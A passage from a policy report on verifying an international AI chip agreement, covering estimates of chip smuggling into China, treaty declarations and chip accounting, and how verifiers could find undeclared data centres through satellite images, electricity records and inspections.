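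The resale estimate starts from the Chinese market, so it doesn't need a detection rate. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. The assumed range for 2024 is 38 to 150 sellers, most of them selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000. The estimate then adds chips that users import without a broker, assuming that brokers handle about 82 percent of the trade. The median for both years is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

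The two estimates overlap, which is some reassurance that neither is wildly wrong, but the combined interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million looks more precise than it should. Epoch AI combined the estimates by averaging random draws from each, which narrows the spread as long as their errors are unrelated. The errors may be related, because some cases appear in both estimates. Supermicro's servers also featured heavily in the Financial Times report that supplies much of the resale evidence for 2025, so the same machines may have been counted in both.

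### How the other estimates compare

Two earlier estimates give similar totals. Grunewald and Fist put the median for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In October 2023, they had given even odds that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort, so their central figure rose about elevenfold after reporters began to investigate. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, projected their CNAS estimate forward to 2025. The table compares the CNAS median for 2024 and the ChinaTalk median for 2025 with those in *Diversion and resale*.

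| Period | Earlier estimate, chips | Newer estimate, chips | Earlier estimate, H100-equivalents | Newer estimate, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | 378,000 | 466,000 | 452,000 | 663,000 |

(The medians for the two years do not add up exactly to the median for both, because each comes from its own simulated distribution.)

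The newer total is 23 percent higher in chips but 47 percent higher in compute. The gap between those figures comes from assumptions about which chips the smugglers moved. Epoch AI thinks about half of those smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is more than twice as fast as the H100. The Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times both support a large Blackwell share. A verifier who knew only how many boxes had crossed a border could misjudge a hidden project's capacity by as much as that gap.

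The three estimates share sources and methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and the resale half of the newer estimate uses the CNAS method and some of its numbers. All three also rely on the same few newspaper investigations. Still, all three put the trade at hundreds of thousands of chips rather than tens of thousands, and the alleged cases alone involve more than 150,000 chips.

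### Prosecutions and new rules in 2026

By November 2026 the US Department of Justice had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations since the start of the Trump administration. The cases vary widely in size. In October federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company on accusations of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an alleged attempt to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from another Californian company and send them through Thailand. Few of these cases have reached a verdict or a plea. Apart from Sun's, one of the firmer results is a plea agreement concerning 1,776 H100s from the company Hao Global. Those chips apparently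 reached China.

Transit countries have also come under pressure. *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) reported that in March 2025 Singapore was investigating whether servers from Dell and Supermicro that went on to Malaysia contained restricted chips. Later that month, Malaysia's trade minister said Washington had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips that arrived there (Fortune, 2025). Malaysia set up a task force and promised tighter rules. Megaspeed's disputed GB300 imports came eight months later. The evidence for them is Malaysia's own trade records, which show the chips entering the country but not where they went next.

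The United States changed its export rules in November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States, in which case they must report the transaction. They also need a licence to send chips to any data centre, in any country, that provides significant compute to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the changes, which were issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that enforces export controls. The second requirement closes a legal route to compute. Chinese companies had been training their models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, as The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports, and the smuggling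 estimates leave that compute out.

A licence requirement lets officials examine a buyer like Company-1 before the servers leave. But a buyer that forges end-user records can also forge an application, and smugglers can move to a sixth country. Grunewald and Fist had proposed tracking the chips themselves. BIS would require notice whenever a controlled chip crossed a border or changed owner, and the chip would periodically prove that it was not in China. They also wanted Congress to reward whistleblowers, and in April 2025 senators from both parties introduced a bill to do so.

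### What would carry over to a treaty

Most of these smugglers were motivated by profit, and they faced very little enforcement. BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly two Mandarin speakers on its staff in 2024. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments limit what it can investigate inside China. Grunewald and Fist estimate that the profits from three reported cases were more than double the bureau's annual enforcement budget. Manufacturers also have little reason to look closely for smuggling, since an exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully.

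A state could be harder to catch than the smugglers were. It would not need to advertise chips for sale, so the resale evidence, which is half the basis for the current estimate, would largely disappear. It could pay a few trusted front companies instead of dozens of brokers who talk to reporters. Its customs officers could issue official papers that misstate what a shipment contains. It could also avoid smuggling by buying its chips openly before an agreement took effect.

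But a treaty would make several of these tricks harder. Company-1 could keep a warehouse full of idle servers because the law only banned sending them to China. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an unexplained warehouse of chips would itself be a violation. Inspectors could also detect dummies with the right stickers by asking the operator to run a computation on the chips. Smugglers today hide their orders among those of thousands of legitimate buyers in lightly regulated markets. If chips could go only to monitored facilities, smugglers would have far fewer orders to hide among.

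The chance of discovery also depends on the number of shipments. If each consignment has a 5 percent chance of discovery, independently of the others, a state that needs 50 would get all of them through only about 8 percent of the time, while a state that needs one would succeed 95 percent of the time. Because one discovery tends to expose earlier shipments, a large project built up this way is fragile, unlike a small one. But even a small project could break the draft treaty's ban within a year. That takes about 80 H100-equivalents, and one of the minor cases on Epoch AI's list involved 400 of the older A100 chips, or 126 H100-equivalents.

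A verifier also has to discover smuggling in time. According to the indictment, the Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, and the charges came almost two and a half years later. Commerce had put a hold on shipments to Company-1 some time before the charges, but billions of dollars' worth of servers had already been delivered. A late prosecution still helps an export-control agency because it punishes the smugglers and deters others, but a verifier enforcing a halt could discover the scheme only after the training run had finished.

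Chips already smuggled into China would be a problem from the first day of any agreement. Sales records list them under companies in other countries, and their owners could not declare them without admitting to having contraband. An amnesty might persuade some owners to come forward. Otherwise, these chips would be among the easiest for a government to leave out of its declaration.

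## Accounting for chips held back or made in secret

An agreement that limits AI chips has to begin with a count. Each government declares the chips on its territory, and the verifier compares the declaration with its own evidence of the total. A government that plans to cheat will leave some chips out, and it can prepare to do so long before the agreement takes effect.

### The opening declaration

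The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give each party 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register would list the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial number of every AI chip in those clusters. Parties would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Earlier arms control treaties involved similar disclosures. Parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 provided inventories of their capital ships, and the START I treaty of 1991 included a classified exchange of coordinates and site diagrams for strategic weapons.

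A crate of chips is much easier to leave off such a list than a battleship, which other navies could see. Scher and colleagues also consider a staged version, in which states would declare clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. That would give intelligence agencies time to improve their searches, but also give states more time to hide smaller clusters.

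### The chip balance

The verifier can check a declaration by drawing up a balance, as a shop does when it takes stock:

undeclared chips = chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips scrapped − chips declared

An honest state with perfect records would have no unexplained chips. Real records contain errors, which can be much larger than the hidden stock the verifier is looking for. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a 5 percent error in the total leaves a million unexplained, twice as many as the hidden project has in Plan A's scenario. To rule out a hidden stock of 10,000, the verifier would have to know the total to within 0.05 percent.

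Chips in transit alone could produce an error of this size. Figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* imply that the main suppliers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. A chip can take weeks or months to get from its maker to a working data centre. If the average delay were one month, about 1.5 million H100-equivalents would be in lorries, server factories and storerooms on the day the agreement began.

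A state could also hide chips by reporting them as scrap. The draft treaty would prevent this by counting broken and surplus chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, but nobody certified the destruction of chips that owners discarded before the agreement. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 148,000 A100s in the first months of 2022, equivalent in computing power to about 47,000 H100s. If their owners had kept a tenth of these and reported them as scrap, the kept chips could reach the treaty's training limit in about six days.

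Serial numbers would make the balance much more useful. If manufacturers handed over their records, the verifier could look for specific chips that left a factory but never appeared on a register. Investigators would then have a buyer and a delivery date to start from, instead of an unexplained total. Inspectors would still have to watch for dummies like those in the Supermicro case.

### What the public ledger can trace

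No public balance of this kind exists. The closest is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which estimates how much of the world's AI compute each large company owns. Koopmanschap and Barten use it to judge how much could be hidden. They report that it traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a named company. Chinese owners have another 1.12 million, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, and treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

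The unit in these figures is wrong. Epoch AI gives 20.2 million as the number of H100-equivalents sold through 2025, not the number of chips. The New York Times seems to have made the same mistake in July 2026, in a passage quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. The difference matters because inspectors count physical chips. Epoch AI converts chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so an A100 counts as about a third of an H100 and Google's TPUv7 counts as 2.3. A gap of a million H100-equivalents could therefore be about three million A100s or 430,000 TPUv7s.

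Most of the world's AI compute is easy to trace because five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. The 3.36 million H100-equivalents under "other" are not especially suspicious. They are grouped together because Epoch AI doesn't have a full breakdown of them, and its *FAQ* says they include chips owned by smaller cloud companies, national AI projects, businesses that buy their own chips and research laboratories.

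The ledger gives the least detail about China, where an American verifier would most want it. It lists all Chinese companies as one owner, and it doesn't record which country any chip is in. A Chinese verifier would learn more about who owns American chips, but a hidden American project could use chips belonging to one of the five big companies without changing any entry. That possibility also weakens the upper bound of a million, which assumes that chips with a known owner are not hidden.

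The entries are estimates. According to the ledger's *Methodology*, Epoch AI's staff start with chipmakers' revenue, divide it using analysts' estimates of each customer's share, and adjust the shares to fit what the customers say they spent. For 2025, they raised their estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from about 11 to 13 percent. Two percent of Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of that year is about 59,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 16 months. A verifier who could read Nvidia's order books would not have to estimate these shares, although the Megaspeed case suggests that the order books have errors too.

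Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers 15 percent of the total. That share appears to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. At that time, 13 American sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered. Coverage had grown to 26 percent by the end of March 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44 percent for September, across 86 sites. The catalogue's *Methodology* gives the latest figure, 46 percent on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent.

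A small research group did this mainly with public documents and commercial satellite images, so a government should be able to do better. Most of the missing half is probably in ordinary data centres that nobody has catalogued yet. The catalogue covers mostly American sites and concentrates on the largest ones, and Epoch AI warns that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. A site just under that size could hold nearly 100,000 H100s.

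### Chips set aside before an agreement

Chips are easiest to hide before anyone starts counting them. The AI Futures Project estimates that a Chinese effort starting a year before Plan A's deal could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. American officials could still strongly suspect a diversion without being able to prove it. The estimate is an 80 percent interval and assumes that both governments act competently. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The same percentages of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 would be 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents.

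A researcher on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute team that wrote the draft treaty guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but says nobody knows. The guess includes chips a state hid beforehand and non-AI chips pooled later. The researcher thinks the number could probably be kept low enough not to be a major concern. But even 10,000 H100s could reach the treaty's training limit in three days. The treaty would then rely on its research ban to keep a run of that size from producing anything dangerous.

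Both estimates are judgements, because nobody has measured a state's secret hoard of AI chips. The closest evidence is Epoch AI's smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, which covers traders supplying many buyers. The two ranges overlap, but they assume different agreements and different amounts of global compute, so the overlap is only weak evidence for either.

Governments could reduce the uncertainty by recording chips' serial numbers and buyers now. Records made before a treaty is expected would be more trustworthy than those a state assembled for its declaration, because fewer people would have had a reason to falsify them. Starting now would also shorten the period in which a state could buy chips without leaving a record.

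### Chips made at home

An imported chip leaves records with a foreign seller and usually with a customs office. In October 2026, Epoch AI introduced a tool that uses customs records to estimate each country's share of AI chip imports. A chip that a state makes and uses at home may leave no record abroad, so the "made" term in the balance can depend largely on what the state itself reports.

For most countries that term is zero, because so few firms make the world's advanced chips. Scher and colleagues note that most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants can run. China is the main exception. Its leading AI chip company, Huawei, shipped chips equivalent to 132,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025, compared with Nvidia's 2.96 million. At that rate Huawei would supply about 530,000 H100-equivalents in a year, slightly more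 than Plan A's hidden project has. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that Huawei could make millions of chips in a year, and that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would then limit its production.

Outsiders can see much of the chip industry, but it is harder to establish what happens inside the factories. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) used satellite images, company records and equipment sales to map a network of factories linked to Huawei. They estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment that year, making it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. Within this network, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had joined two of its plants with an overhead track that could carry wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut. One plant was under American sanctions, while the other could import equipment freely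 because it officially made only older kinds of chip. Patel and colleagues thought it obvious that the two were sharing.

Hiding part of a known factory's output is therefore a more realistic risk than building a secret factory. At Huawei's 2025 production rate, China would gain about 26,000 H100-equivalents a year by leaving 5 percent of the chips out of its declaration.

The draft treaty would have inspectors follow chips from fabrication through packaging and assembly, and would halt production at any plant where they could not. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors could watch the gates of designated plants and weigh or sometimes x-ray any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Gate checks would work less well for chips, which a worker could carry out in a bag, so inspectors would need to count parts inside the plant. They could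 also compare the number of finished chips with the wafers and memory used. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip components describes a rough public version of this comparison. A plant could still report good chips as defective, so inspectors would also have to account for rejects.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a state could not secretly build a factory for leading AI chips today, because the plant would be too large and complex. It would also need machines from a handful of suppliers and, at least in 2024, continuing help from abroad. Patel and colleagues estimated that year that if the United States cut off all equipment containing American technology, existing Chinese plants would be severely handicapped or unusable within six months. This dependence will shrink as Chinese firms learn to make the machines themselves.

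A hidden project might use slower chips made in a simpler factory. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that secret factories become more feasible as compute thresholds fall, but they expect such a factory to remain larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied. Their argument is convincing for a factory built from scratch, but less so for a declared factory that makes ordinary chips and could switch some of its lines to AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that a chip's function is hard to tell from the outside.

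### The "dark compute" report

In April 2026, The Star's news story *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, reprinted from the South China Morning Post, seemed to show that China had an enormous undisclosed stock of chips. It cited a Chinese ministry's figure of 1,882 exaflops (1,882 billion billion operations per second) for the country's AI computing power, more than 6,000 times the power of the Chinese machines on the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers.

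The comparison is weak, as the story partly acknowledges. The ministry counted the simple operations that AI uses, while the Top500 measures more demanding ones. Converting the ministry's figure to the Top500's standard reduces it to 120–230 exaflops. China had also stopped submitting its most advanced machines to the ranking, so the Top500 was not an estimate of the country's AI compute.

The ministry's figure of 1,882 exaflops is better compared with estimates of China's chips. It equals about 1.9 million H100s if the ministry counted 16-bit operations, or about 950,000 if it counted 8-bit operations. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 China had 1.12 million H100-equivalents from legal and domestic sources, or about 1.8 million including its central estimate of smuggled chips. The official figure therefore roughly matches existing outside estimates. This is not evidence against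 a hidden stock, since a government that had one would presumably leave it out of its published statistics.

### Gaming chips and worn-out chips

All of these totals leave out gaming graphics cards. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for Nvidia's chip sales counts only the company's flagship AI chips, though it notes that some AI practitioners use gaming cards. The draft treaty would cover a large cluster of gaming cards, because it measures a cluster's total capacity, whatever its chips were designed for. But it would not restrict trade in non-AI chips between its members, so a verifier might have no register of who bought them. The researcher who guessed at the number of unmonitored chips thinks buying gaming cards in bulk and modifying them would be especially easy to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer chips from their analysis, though they expect these chips to become more useful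 with training methods that need less communication.

A hidden stock will also shrink as chips fail, if the state can't replace them. No good public estimate exists of how fast this happens. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that developers have used each generation of chips to train leading models for about four years. But that figure reflects when companies upgrade, and a hidden project without newer chips would keep its old ones running for as long as it could. It could also store some as spares.

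If a fifth of a hidden stock failed every year, a hoard of 100,000 H100s would fall to about 41,000 after four years, which could still complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in under a day. A 25 percent annual improvement in training efficiency would offset these losses, and Scher and colleagues use an estimate of threefold a year for recent progress. Waiting for hidden chips to wear out would therefore help the verifier only if the agreement had also stopped nearly all research into better training methods.

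## Finding an undeclared data centre above ground

To train a model on undeclared chips, a state has to install them in a building, supply it with electricity and remove the heat. A verifier looking for the building would list candidates from documents and tips, study each one in satellite images, and compare the images with electricity records if it could get them. Nobody has published such a search against a government that was trying to hide a data centre, so most of the evidence comes from researchers who map commercial ones.

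### Finding candidates

By late November 2026, Epoch AI's catalogue of large AI data centres had grown to 96 sites, whose computer equipment could draw 15.1 gigawatts at full load. Its staff first hear of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other people's databases. Sometimes a report names only a county. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the staff searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, found large new buildings on it, and saw that they matched an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft buildings near a Meta site in Ohio.

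In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the permit gives their number and capacity. Permit applications for gas turbines may include blueprints and the owner's name.

A government running a secret project would publish none of this, but it would still have to buy equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a survey of verification methods by Baker and colleagues (2025), points out that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, and that suppliers' public statements and confidential records could help reveal hidden sites. An order for industrial cooling equipment that matches no known building would be a good lead.

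Leads matter because satellite images alone are a poor way to start a search. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that even very large data centres may look too generic for an analyst to pick out without already knowing their location. Cost is a smaller obstacle for a government. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so covering all of China once would cost roughly $145 million at that price. Images sharp enough to identify cooling equipment cost more.

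### Reading a building from above

Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units look like boxes with fans on top and sit on the roof or around the building. Backup generators stand in rows along the walls. A substation, which converts power from the grid to a lower voltage, is usually nearby. These features vary by country. For example, an American substation is typically an open yard full of metal frames, while Chinese operators often put theirs inside a building. A big building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

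The cooling equipment also helps analysts estimate a site's size, because almost all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat. Epoch AI's researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans, then estimate how much heat each unit can remove from a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. They calculate:

power drawn by computer equipment = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

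The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. For one building at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the model's estimate of cooling capacity came within 1 percent of the figure in a permit document. Epoch AI thinks that about 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, but its researchers adjusted the model using some of the same sites they checked it against, so it may be less accurate on unfamiliar designs. Misidentifying the equipment causes much larger errors. When the researchers treated air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin as cooling towers, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

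Some large data centres have no obvious cooling equipment outside. A standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips without visible fans. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as newer chips produce more heat in the same space, but a hidden project with older chips could still copy it.

### Two sites under observation

The Federation of American Scientists, which also uses satellite images to study nuclear sites, tested what such images can reveal about two known data centres. The first was a 100-megawatt project in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Images show two fenced construction yards in May 2024, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. In April 2025 Khazna said that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from earlier that month shows large areas without foundations, and the metal framework still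 looked unfinished in August. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase, but outsiders could use the images to check its claims.

The Federation of American Scientists concluded that satellite images are better for tracking construction than for monitoring a finished site. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, and the work changes a large area of ground. Before the roof goes on, an image may show the planned layout of the chip racks. Afterwards, there may be little to see except parked cars. A verifier that suspects a finished building should therefore check older images of the site.

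A state could avoid much of this exposure by moving into an existing building. The second case, xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, occupies a former appliance factory, but an October 2025 image still shows three substations, cooling towers, air-cooled chillers and rows of gas turbines. Estimates of the site's power based on its cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published plan for 300. A verifier could tell from these estimates that the site was large, but not whether it kept to a precise limit.

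In Memphis, outsiders also caught an operator exceeding a limit. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from a commissioned flight in spring 2025 showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. Outsiders could also have counted the turbines in satellite images, without needing permission to fly over the site.

Outsiders can also estimate the size of sites in China, where an American verifier would have less access to local records. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated the computing capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at roughly 78,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre by compute.

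Thermal cameras can help show whether a finished building is in use. SynMax's *From land clearing to thermal signatures* describes a drone flight in March 2026 over a 50-megawatt building with a reported start date of October 2025. Its cooling equipment was in place, but the roof was uniformly cold, so SynMax concluded that the building was not yet operating. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, so it has a reason to publish its successes. A state could keep a foreign drone away from a secret site, leaving the verifier with less detailed thermal images from space.

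### How detection gets harder as sites shrink

All of these sites are much larger than a hidden project would need to be under the strictest proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how the visible evidence changes as a facility gets smaller.

| Facility size | Continuous power draw | Cooling equipment visible outside | Where similar equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 megawatts | Tall cooling towers or large chiller plants | Much larger buildings |
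| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 100 kilowatts | Small outdoor condensers beside a 12-metre container | Ordinary commercial buildings |

The largest of these facilities stands out because its cooling plant is much bigger than a building of its size normally needs. Ten thousand H100-equivalents fit in about 2,000 square metres, and cooling towers are much more common on larger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings. But the country has millions of smaller commercial buildings, so at least tens of thousands of them have cooling towers. An analyst would therefore have to rely on the size of the towers, since most small buildings that have them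 need only a compact unit on the roof.

At 1,000 H100-equivalents the mismatch mostly disappears, because data centres of this size can use air-cooled chillers, long boxes that also serve many ordinary buildings. At 100 H100-equivalents, the facility fits in a shipping container, and its cooling looks like the packaged air conditioning on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Aircraft can take sharper pictures from more angles, but the pictures still don't show what is behind the walls.

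An experiment gives some support to this analysis. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published an image classifier to detect data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four sites below that size, which were 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many large sites were in the sample or how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centres. The sample size matters because a classifier that found all of 20 large sites, for example, could still plausibly miss as many as 14 percent of large sites in general. The false-alarm rate matters because a classifier that labelled every large building a data centre would also find every large site, and because even a low rate would produce an unmanageable list across a whole country.

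More importantly, nobody had tried to hide these sites. The result shows that a program can recognise data centres of ordinary design, but it may be weak evidence that a program could recognise one designed to look like something else. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies might do better. If a state actively concealed its facilities, they think a verifier could not rule out hidden ones of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the larger ones to be difficult to conceal.

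Whether a 10-megawatt detection limit is good enough depends on how much computation the agreement allows. Breaking a ban at 10^27 FLOP within a year would take 80,000 H100s, which would draw well over 10 megawatts. But a container with 100 H100s could break the draft treaty's ban at 10^24 FLOP in less than ten months, and inspectors would be very unlikely to find the container in satellite images.

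### Electricity records

Electricity records offer a separate check. Most commercial buildings use much more power during the day than at night, while a data centre's load is large and fairly steady. A verifier with access to a utility's records could look for that pattern, then see whether the customer's stated business explains it.

A utility can easily see a 10-megawatt load, but it is harder to tell what is using the power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, which probably leaves out many company-owned and Chinese sites. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories can also run around the clock. So do cryptocurrency mines, which use many specialised computers to earn digital currency. American officials have identified 137 of these mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts and some sites as large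 as 500 megawatts. At 1 megawatt, the possible users include hospitals and cold-storage warehouses. At 100 kilowatts, there are millions of possible users in the United States alone.

The verifier also needs the utility to cooperate. In a state hiding a project, the utility may answer to the same government, and it could falsify the records or leave the site out of them. The substation and power lines would still be visible if the site used the grid. In Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists inferred that the third substation could supply about 150 megawatts because it was roughly the same size as one whose planned capacity the utility had published. The utility's announcement gave the same figure for the addition.

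An owner could hide a data centre from both visual detection and power monitoring by disguising it as a facility that normally uses as much electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two methods as independent, because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of electricity. That reasoning applies when the owner has disguised only the outside of the building.

### Disguise as a factory, mine or ordinary business

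A factory that already uses a lot of electricity is an obvious place to put a hidden data centre. Scher and colleagues note that smelters and desalination plants can draw as much power as a large AI site. The factory's substation and power lines would need no new explanation, and its existing buildings could hide the server racks.

The factory's output would still have to match its electricity use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. An aluminium smelter using that much would produce roughly 80,000 tonnes of metal a year, enough to fill about nine lorries a day. If little metal left the site, the verifier would have good reason to ask where the power was going. A state could make the mismatch smaller by diverting a small part of a very large smelter's supply, so that production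 fell only slightly. It would then have to hide the cooling equipment, because chips need large amounts of cool air or water, while smelters release much of their heat in hot exhaust gas. A chemical plant might be better cover, since it could already have cooling towers.

A cryptocurrency mine would be an even more convincing disguise from outside, because it has racks of hot computers, a substation, cooling equipment and a steady load. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal satellite images, published one of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, that shows the cooling systems and substations. An image like this would not establish whether the machines inside were mining bitcoin or training a model. The operator could try to support the disguise with earnings records, but would have trouble deceiving an inspector, because bitcoin-mining chips are built for one calculation and can't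 train AI models. The disguise also works only where mines are unremarkable. China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, so a large mine there would itself attract attention.

A state could also present the site as an ordinary data centre that stores files or runs websites, which would explain the cooling, generators and power supply. It might declare the building but not the AI chips inside it. Unusually heavy cooling for the floor area might give the site away, but a verifier would probably have to go inside to be sure. Baker and colleagues suggest adapting a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check a facility's design information. Similar checks on data centres could help establish that they contain no hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

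Smaller sites need less elaborate cover. A 1-megawatt facility could occupy part of a hospital or cold-storage warehouse without adding equipment that looked out of place. A satellite analyst probably would not notice it, though the people who worked there might.

Disguising a large site would mainly delay an inspection. Scher and colleagues would treat unusual power use as grounds for inspecting a site, and an inspector could immediately tell a rack of AI chips from a smelting furnace. The disguise would therefore work best if the state could keep the site off the verifier's list or refuse the visit.

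### Why power reveals less as chips improve

Each new generation of chips does more computation with the same electricity, so the same power estimate implies more compute as chips improve. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the site has about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the site will have 904,000 on 395 megawatts, or about four and a half times the compute on less than twice the power.

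The change is clearer in a comparison of individual buildings. Epoch AI estimates each of the five at about 79 megawatts. The table shows how much compute each one adds, assuming Google keeps the original chips in the older buildings.

| Building | Start of operation | Compute added, H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 2,000 watts |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 1,600 watts |
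| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 700 watts |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 260 watts |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 200 watts |

The fifth building would have ten times the compute of the first with the same power supply. The last two rows are uncertain because Google had not started either building when satellites photographed the site in May 2026, and Epoch AI had to guess which chips they would contain. But the gain in efficiency fits the wider trend. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 1 megawatt after five years. A facility that now has conspicuous cooling towers could then use the same kind of chillers as a supermarket.

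If better training methods also continue to reduce the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, the power needed would fall almost fivefold a year. A project that needs 10 megawatts today would need about 400 kilowatts in two years.

A hidden project would benefit from the hardware half of this trend only if it could obtain new chips. Otherwise, its original stockpile would keep using the same amount of power. If older chips used as much power per H100-equivalent as Google's first building, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 20 megawatts, so an old stockpile would be easier to find than a new one of the same capacity.

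The verifier may not know which kind of chip a site uses. When Epoch AI lacks direct information about a site's chips, it infers the type from the owner's purchases, but a secret site might have no known owner and no record of purchases. A building with 10 megawatts of computer equipment could hold about 5,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Google's first building, or 50,000 at that of its projected fifth. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 16 years with the smaller number and about 19 months with the larger.

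## Finding a data centre underground, under water or off the grid

To hide a data centre from satellite photography, a state could put it in a tunnel or on the seabed. It could also generate its own electricity, so that no utility has a record of the site, and cut the site off from outside networks. Each measure removes some evidence, but none gets rid of the heat the chips produce.

### Where the heat goes

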